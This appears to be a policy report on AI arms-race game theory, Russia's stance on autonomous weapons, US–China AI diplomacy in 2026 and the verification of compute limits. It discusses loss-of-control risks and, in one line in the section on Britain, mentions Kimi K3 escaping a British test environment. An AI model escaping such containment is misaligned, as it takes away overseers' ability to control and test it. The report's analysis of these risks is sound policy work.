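In papers for the expert group on these weapons in Geneva, Russia has made several arguments:

- International humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary.
- Countries have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which makes a ban premature.
- Automation can reduce harm to civilians, because machines don't get tired, frightened or angry.
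- People should keep control, but each country should decide for itself how.

Defining autonomous weapons is a real difficulty for treaty writers, since a missile that homes in on a ship's radar also finds its own target. But countries usually settle definitions in negotiations, and Russia has voted in the General Assembly against starting them. The last argument would leave very little to verify, because a country could call a preset time limit or a restricted target area "human control" and nobody outside could object.

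The Geneva group works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda, and delegates had to meet informally. Like Russia, the United States long resisted a binding treaty, and in November 2025 the two countries voted against that year's resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

### Where Russia fits in Western policy

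If the United States and China both paused frontier AI development for a year, Russia would still have too few chips to overtake them, whatever Putin decided. Americans who argue against a slowdown sometimes name Russia and China together as rivals who would not stop, which is misleading when the proposal is a limit on frontier models. American negotiators could agree on pacing with Beijing first and deal with Moscow later.

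A long or very strict halt would be different. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. GigaChat 3 Ultra, with 36 billion active parameters, would reach the limit after about 4.6 trillion tokens. Developers often train large models on more than that, so Sber is probably already training at a scale the treaty would ban. If Russia stayed outside such a treaty for decades, it could slowly catch up, or let foreign developers train models there that they could not train at home.

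Evidence about China is a poor guide to how Russia would respond. Chinese leaders hear from scientists who have for years warned about loss of control, and TC260 now writes about self-improving AI. Leading Chinese developers also sell to foreign programmers and care what they think. Russia has few of these influences. Its developers serve mostly domestic customers, and its government wants autonomous weapons now for the war it is fighting.

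Russia also has different incentives. A global limit would restrict it little at first and could stop the leaders in AI from pulling further ahead, so Moscow might welcome one even without believing in the danger. It might also refuse, or demand sanctions relief in return, because the talks would give it leverage that its AI industry doesn't. Putin has said nothing that settles which is more likely.

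Misuse is the more immediate problem. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which had been sent by email to government bodies. Once inside a computer, it used a Qwen model on Hugging Face to write commands for collecting information and copying documents. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. An ordinary programmer could have written the commands, so the model added little. But Russian hackers evidently don't need a Russian frontier model, because they can use whatever models Chinese or American developers publish.

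Hugging Face could cut off a program that depended on its service, but not a copy of the model running in Moscow. Developers and defenders, mostly outside Russia, therefore make the decisions that most affect what Russian hackers can do with AI. The developers choose which abilities to leave out of open models, and the defenders repair vulnerable software. When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, it slightly limited Russian hackers too.

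Western governments will need to deal with Moscow directly on military AI. A treaty that most countries signed without Russia could discourage companies from supplying parts for autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the Russian army. Russia may be more likely to accept narrower agreements, especially on keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and its leaders have their own reasons to fear a false alarm.

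Governments could also learn more about Russian models without asking permission. Because Sber published GigaChat 3 Ultra's weights, CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could test the model's hacking ability and safeguards, as they have tested Kimi and DeepSeek. The results would show how much work had gone into preventing misuse, though not what Sber's managers believe about catastrophic risk.

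## How uncertainty about a rival changes the best choice

American officials can't learn from testing a Russian or Chinese model what Moscow or Beijing would do if the United States held back, so they have to choose without knowing. But they can work out how confident they would need to be that a rival would hold back too, and how the confidence required depends on the danger of AI and the chance of catching a rival that cheats.

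### A worked example

Suppose the United States and one rival each choose between racing and restraint, which means accepting a limit on frontier AI. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome would be for the United States, with higher numbers being better.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The US restrains | 8 | 0 |
| The US races | 6 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here because the United States would gain a large lead but still risk an accident with its own AI.

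Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. American restraint is then worth 8p on average, and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when

8p > 6p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 0.5. An official who thinks the rival is 70 percent likely to restrain should restrain (5.6 against 4.8). One who thinks it is 30 percent likely should race (2.4 against 3.2).

The threshold depends on how much the official would lose from each mistake. The official loses 2 points by racing against a rival that would have shown restraint (8 minus 6), and also loses 2 points by showing restraint while the rival races (2 minus 0). Because these losses are equal, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to show restraint too. If the loss from misplaced trust were three times the loss from a needless race, the official would need to be more than 75 percent sure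 of the rival's restraint.

Changing one payoff at a time gives these results:

| Change | Restraint is better when | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8p > 4p + 2 | 1/2 |
| Racing alone is worth 9, not 6 | 8p > 7p + 2 | None |
| Restraining alone is worth 1, not 0 | 7p + 1 > 4p + 2 | 1/3 |
| A mutual race is worth 1, not 2 | 8p > 5p + 1 | 1/3 |

If racing alone is worth 9, restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than 2. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the United States should then race even against a rival that is certain to restrain.

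Restraining alone is less harmful to the United States if it can detect cheating early and resume development before the rival gets far ahead. An official who put p at 40 percent would then switch from racing to restraint, even with no change in their view of China.

The real threshold could be far from 50 percent. But writing the payoffs down helps two officials see whether they disagree about China's intentions, the value of a lead or the danger of AI, and it makes an option harder to overlook. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favored building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Speaker Johnson's warning about a moratorium has a similar gap, because it considers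 only the case where America stops and China continues.

### Which game the two countries are in

Suppose racing alone is worth 9 and the rival has the same payoffs as the United States. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where both will race and get 2 each, although each would get 8 if both showed restraint.

If racing alone is worth only 6, the two countries are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each country prefers to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Jervis explains it with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who much prefers stag may still chase a rabbit for fear that another hunter will do so first.

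Which strategic game a country is in depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models this. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If one country builds it first and keeps control, that country gains W and its rival loses W. The builder loses control with probability q, in which case both countries lose D. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint when q is greater than W/(W + D).

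If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50 percent. When each side has an even chance of winning a race, the same payoffs imply that restraint is better when p is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). With disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

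| Chance that the builder loses control | Game | How sure a country must be that its rival will restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 20% | Assurance game | More than 44% |
| 50% | Assurance game | More than 11% |

The two countries may have different preferences about racing. If American officials put the chance of losing control of AI at 20 percent and Chinese officials put it at 5 percent, Washington would want mutual restraint and Beijing would still prefer to race. Chinese opinions about AI danger therefore matter even to an American who doesn't care about Chinese goodwill. CAICT's low ranking of loss of control is a bad sign for an agreement, although some Chinese officials may take the danger more seriously than CAICT does.

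*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that supporters of a race have already accepted most of what makes it an assurance game. They think superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraining alone 0. Restraint would then be the better choice for a country that was just over 11 percent confident its rival would also hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect.

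They also describe how this could fail. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, they will build theirs first. The two countries could therefore end up racing even though both would prefer to stop.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that each can choose only whether to speed up by spending less on reducing risks. When the gain from being first is greater than the perceived risk, both are likely to speed up. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is useful for thinking about pacing, but its assumptions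 rule out a permanent halt.

A lead complicates the choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a follower, and assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In one version the winner takes everything and luck matters little. Their formulas then give these results for two evenly matched countries:

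- Both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- They are in an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad.
- Both pause, whatever the other does, if it is worse than that.

The leading country needs less fear of catastrophe than the follower before it will pause, because the leader will probably win anyway, while the follower's only chance may be to cut corners. A longer American lead, which both Amodei and McGuire want, could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing. McGuire could answer that the model leaves out bargaining, and that a country far behind may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the formulas.

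### The security dilemma

Two countries that both want to show restraint may still frighten each other into racing, even if each is only trying to protect itself. Jervis illustrates this security dilemma with the British navy. Britain needed its navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

AI models that find software flaws create a similar problem, because they could protect American systems or help shut down a Chinese power grid. China's state security minister has already warned about such models and called for more Chinese technology.

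According to Jervis, the dilemma is worse when leaders don't notice it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only countries planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A leader who thinks this way will treat a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, treating an aggressor as merely frightened. British leaders did this with Hitler in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War.

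Fear of being cheated is the strongest cause of the dilemma. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, which is why early detection lowers the threshold in the worked example. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

### Cheap and costly signals

A government can try to raise its rival's estimate of p by showing that it intends to restrain itself. But a dishonest government could send some of the same signals and lose almost nothing. Xi's statement in July that AI should always remain under human control is one such signal, because he could have made it whether or not he would accept a limit on Chinese models.

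A costly signal requires a sacrifice that a government or company planning to race would rather avoid. Anthropic's delay in training its next model was a costly signal, but the sacrifice was small, and Beijing learned more from it about Anthropic than about the US government.

Suppose American officials think there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing sincerely wants restraint. If 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would make a certain speech, hearing it should raise the officials' estimate only to 43 percent. If 60 percent of sincere governments but only 10 percent of insincere ones would make a certain sacrifice, seeing it should raise the estimate from 40 to 80 percent. In the worked example, only the sacrifice would justify switching to restraint.

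Advanced AI makes even costly signals less reliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Breaking a promise might damage the country's reputation today, but that damage could look trivial if AI gave it overwhelming power. A sincere president also can't guarantee what a successor will want. Patell and Guest add that rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they will also be unsure whether such power is possible and whether the United States is close to having it.

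### When more information raises the risk

People often assume that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that the opposite can be true. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
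2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
4. The AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level.
5. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

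They then find the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either team's capability has an even chance of winning and gains little by cutting safety. If both teams know they are almost level, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both make deep cuts. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks. When enmity is lower, learning about the rival can make the race safer, as the second row shows.

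In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states choose how much safety to give up for speed, and a number called decisiveness, m, sets how much a small lead matters. A state ahead by 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 percent when m is 10.

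Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When both states know each other's capabilities, the risk rises only if decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, this knowledge lowers the risk, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. States that don't know their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

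The paper illustrates the benefits of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik shows the opposite effect, because clear evidence of a close Soviet rival led Washington to speed up its satellite program. Both cases were chosen to fit the model, so they help explain it but are weaker as tests of it. The missile race was also more about how many missiles each side had than about neglecting technical safety.

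The US and China can both see from public rankings that the best Chinese AI models are only months behind. If self-improving AI could make a lead of a few months permanent, a small lead would largely determine who wins, and publishing such rankings may make the race more dangerous. If progress depends more on luck and on how well companies use their models, publishing them is more likely to make the race safer.

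Both models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. Information about whether a rival is keeping an agreement is different because it directly affects p. The safest inspection would therefore confirm that a country was obeying a limit without revealing how good its best model was.

### One rival overestimated, another trusted too much

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The fear was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944.

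Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army decided that one would not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale. Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterward, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Edward Teller had earlier feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be extremely unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some worry remained until the test. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The decision to begin is easy to defend given what the Allies knew in 1939,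 but the failure to reconsider in late 1944 is harder to justify, because the original reason had disappeared by then and the project was continuing through momentum and for other uses.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows the danger of trusting a rival too much. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but did not require routine inspections. It then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

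The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. It could therefore tolerate cheating, as in the version of the worked example where restraining alone is worth more. A rival's secret lead in superintelligence might be much harder to survive. Soviet scientists also suspected the Americans of cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, said he had believed this until he visited the old American facilities in 1991.

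Better information would have helped in both cases. The Allies needed to know what Germany could build, and the treaty's other members needed to know whether the Soviet Union was obeying it.

### Many firms, divided governments and changing minds

The worked example has two players, each with a single set of aims. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states. AI adds further complications.

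Companies building frontier AI compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 1, μ at 2 and nobody knowing any team's capability, going from two teams to five can raise the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can discourage American companies from cooperating on safety. Beijing might think that Washington chose the resulting race, and Washington could make the same mistake about competition among Chinese startups.

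Governments are also divided internally. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders in one government may disagree about what is uncertain. China's security ministry could favor an agreement that its industry ministry opposed, and a US election could replace the people who signed one. A single value of p therefore combines guesses about who will prevail inside the other government and for how long.

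The simplest models also treat p as fixed, though it may depend on what the United States does. American talk of a race could push Beijing into one, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

In the worked example, p was the same whether or not the United States restrained. Suppose instead that the rival would always race if the United States did, but might restrain if it saw the United States restrain first. Racing would then be worth 2, and restraint would be worth 8 times the chance that the rival restrained too. Restraint would be the better choice if that chance was above 25 percent, half the original threshold.

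But American pressure might also make the rival hold back. Suppose the rival would hold back half the time if the United States raced and a quarter of the time if the United States held back. Racing would then be worth 4 and holding back 2. McGuire's case for tightening chip controls before bargaining depends on pressure having this effect, whereas the AI Futures Project hopes that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious. To choose between these views, officials would need evidence of how Beijing responds to changes in American policy.

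## What US–China talks have produced and whether an agreement could be checked

Official US–China talks offer some evidence of how Beijing responds to American policy, but the record is short. Since 2023 the two governments have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have also said that humans should control nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, major military action. Neither government has accepted a limit on its AI development or an inspection by the other.

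### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but set no limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

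Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. Each side published its own account, and there was no second round.

Relations at the United Nations were smoother that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution is binding.

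On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so it is the firmest joint commitment so far. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the commitment. It covers the decision to launch, but not the use of AI in early-warning systems or in software that recommends targets, and it provides no way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

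### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. China did not say in its announcement what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested something broader, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

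Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave both sides a concrete example of the danger from models that are good at hacking. On the day the visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, cited Mythos as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. The think tank warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and said only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective rules.

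The essay shows that Chinese security analysts were thinking about Mythos, but not that the model led Xi to negotiate. Mythos may equally have made Beijing more eager to catch up, as the state security minister's September essay suggests.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took about four months. The first took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

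Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but it reported no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders left their technology competition unresolved.

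The two governments used different names for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press release, but negotiators of a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would have to specify whether the term covered every chatbot or only systems far more capable than people.

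Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such details in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account of the Chinese state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the talks who said there had been too little time in September. The post listed three topics:

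- A shared way of grading AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.
- A fuller role for China and other countries in discussions about AI.

Consequences for failing to report would go well beyond anything Washington has described in public. The post, from a state broadcaster's account, is not an official Chinese position, but the broadcaster would be unlikely to suggest the idea if Beijing strongly opposed it.

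Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That overlaps with the Chinese list, because governments need a way to measure a risk before they can grade it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate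 the first version of the agreement but probably not the second.

The Chinese account was more cautious. In Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The report attributes this call to Xi alone, in a sentence that does not mention weapons. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the agreement between the two sides was to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

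The evidence for the military understanding is therefore mainly Bessent's word, whereas both governments published the Lima statement. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent had no obvious reason to invent an agreement that Beijing could deny, but he had a reason to make a vague exchange sound like an achievement.

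It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin. If officials did meet, they are not known to have announced any results. The discussion between the presidents may have replaced the dialogue, or it may have been delayed. Trump and Xi could take up the subject again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

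### Who speaks for each government

China's Foreign Ministry led its side of the Geneva talks in 2024, but its Commerce Ministry announced the first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of the trade talks. Neither ministry supervises AI developers day to day, so an American negotiator seeking a promise about model testing would also need support from the Cyberspace Administration of China, and probably approval from the Party leadership.

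The advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that they are held regularly and have the attention of both presidents. But the Commerce Ministry mainly handles tariffs and export controls, so its officials will see a safety proposal as something to trade for access to chips.

The American side has a similar problem. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the dialogue, but the government's model testers at CAISI belong to the Commerce Department. Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions but played them down.

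The American officials who went to Geneva lost their posts when the administration changed in January 2025, and their successors had to start again with Chinese counterparts, most of whom had stayed. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Beijing has good reason to doubt that a later president would keep an informal promise. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Chips and conflicting aims

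Chinese officials have brought up export controls since the first talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips again. The new rules also cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, one of the loopholes Anthropic had complained about. Caixin reported the following week that Washington had blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including one with links to Alibaba.

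Xi still met Trump and called for closer contact on AI, so Beijing was willing to keep talking about AI, at least in general statements, while Washington tightened the controls. This is mild evidence that denying China chips doesn't make all cooperation impossible. It is weak evidence about whether China would accept a limit on development, which would require China to give up much more than a meeting does. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the chip dispute was unresolved.

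The governments also want different things from the talks. Washington's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Restricting open weights would be the most direct way to do that, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Beijing would give up a commercial advantage, while American companies with closed models would give up almost nothing. China's draft export controls cover some hacking technology, so the two governments might agree on a narrow rule about models that are unusually good at cyberattacks.

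Beijing emphasizes every country's right to develop AI and wants the United Nations to be the main forum. Two days after the September agreement, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the call for the UN to play that role and promised to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules written by the United States, and that developing countries must have a say. Trump rejects global AI regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

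The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests is a precedent for getting around this disagreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it among themselves and then opened it to all other countries. Washington and Beijing could similarly settle a technical rule first and take it to the United Nations afterward. Beijing could present the result as multilateral, and Washington would not have to negotiate with more than 190 countries.

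### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year. Chinese officials said it would help countries share technology, give poorer countries better access to AI, and bring national rules and standards closer together. They described it as a complement to the United Nations.

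The 2025 outline covered access to AI more than its dangers, and it gave the organization no power to inspect developers or limit what they build. Many governments have good reason to want that access, because they have few chips and no frontier developers. China would benefit too, since countries that adopted its standards would probably buy more of its products.

Western governments that stay out will have no influence over those standards, but joining would lend their authority to a body that China hosts and would probably dominate. They could reduce that risk by taking part only in technical work, such as agreeing on common definitions of AI incidents. Limits on frontier models need a much smaller group of countries, because only a few have frontier developers or make advanced chips.

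### Britain and the European Union

Britain opened its own government dialogue on AI with China in 2025, but the dialogue is not known to have produced a joint commitment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more useful, because it can test Chinese open models without asking permission and has already done so.

Beijing is unlikely to accept Britain as a neutral referee, because Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration and AISI relies on American companies for early access to their models. But AISI could give Chinese developers details of weaknesses it finds in their models before publishing, or run the same test as Shanghai AI Laboratory on the same open model and compare results. Neither would require Britain to choose between its alliance and its contacts with China, provided the tests didn't reveal attack methods.

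Britain also has a practical reason to want a wider incident channel, because one between only Washington and Beijing would not clearly cover an accident like Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment.

The European Union has more power over companies. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whose developers must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine the developer.

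The EU AI Act gives Europe a way to get safety evidence from Chinese companies without a treaty. A company could refuse and leave the European market, though people could still download weights it had already published. No Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply. The Act will probably work better on companies with more to lose in Europe, such as Alibaba, than on startups with few European customers.

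European governments can also decide how closely to follow American chip policy. Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's chipmaking machines from China, so the Netherlands and its partners could ask for something in return, such as a role in the talks with Beijing or an American commitment to outside testing. Selling the machines to China to show independence would be much riskier, because Europe could not take them back if the talks failed.

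A European rule would also be more credible in Beijing if the Commission enforced it equally against American companies. That could provoke Washington, and European officials would have to keep safety decisions separate from trade disputes with either country.

### The size of what inspectors would look for

None of the announcements from the three summits in 2026 described a way to verify a limit on AI development. Some limits would be much harder to verify than others. The table shows roughly what a developer would need to complete a training run in 90 days. It assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and that the data center uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

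| Operations in the training run | H100 chips needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's proposed ban starts here) | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | About 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

Satellites could detect the construction, power lines and cooling equipment of a 450-megawatt site, which uses as much electricity as about 375,000 American homes. But 320 chips would fit in one large room, and a cheater willing to take a year could do the same work with about 80. This is why MIRI wants to monitor every group of more than 16 chips.

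McGuire's claim that nobody could verify an agreement is therefore too strong for a limit on only the largest training runs, but fairly accurate today for a ban at MIRI's level. A high limit, however, would become less effective as algorithms improve. Epoch AI has estimated that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

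### Counting chips

Chip counts would show whether a country had more computing power than it admitted. Each side would declare its advanced chips and their locations, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample. If 2 percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. That sample size would be enough whether a country had declared 10,000 chips or a million.

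Random checks can't find chips that nobody declared. Inspectors would need to compare the declarations with production records, starting at the few factories that can make advanced AI chips and the fast memory those chips use. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under a 1987 treaty, when each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

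The US government has records of licensed chip exports, but the smuggling cases show how incomplete they are. It has no comparable records for Huawei's chips and has to estimate production from outside. A cheater could hide part of a factory's output, buy smuggled chips or rent computing power in a country outside the agreement.

Chips that report their own location could help check an agreement, and some members of Congress want to require this feature for exported chips. Beijing would be suspicious of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. China would probably accept such a device only if its own engineers could examine the design, and the United States would want to examine the designs of Chinese chips too.

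### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips and get some idea of what they were doing from the cabling, network traffic and power use. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions.

Governments and private researchers already find large data centers using satellite images, building permits and electricity records, but no government is known to let a rival inspect its AI data centers. Placing evaluators inside American companies, as Amodei wants, would be useful practice for such inspections.

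A cheater could spread the work over several ordinary-looking sites or use military facilities, which neither country would readily open to inspectors. Training methods are also changing in ways that make the wiring between chips less useful as evidence. In reinforcement learning, chips in different places can generate a model's practice attempts separately.

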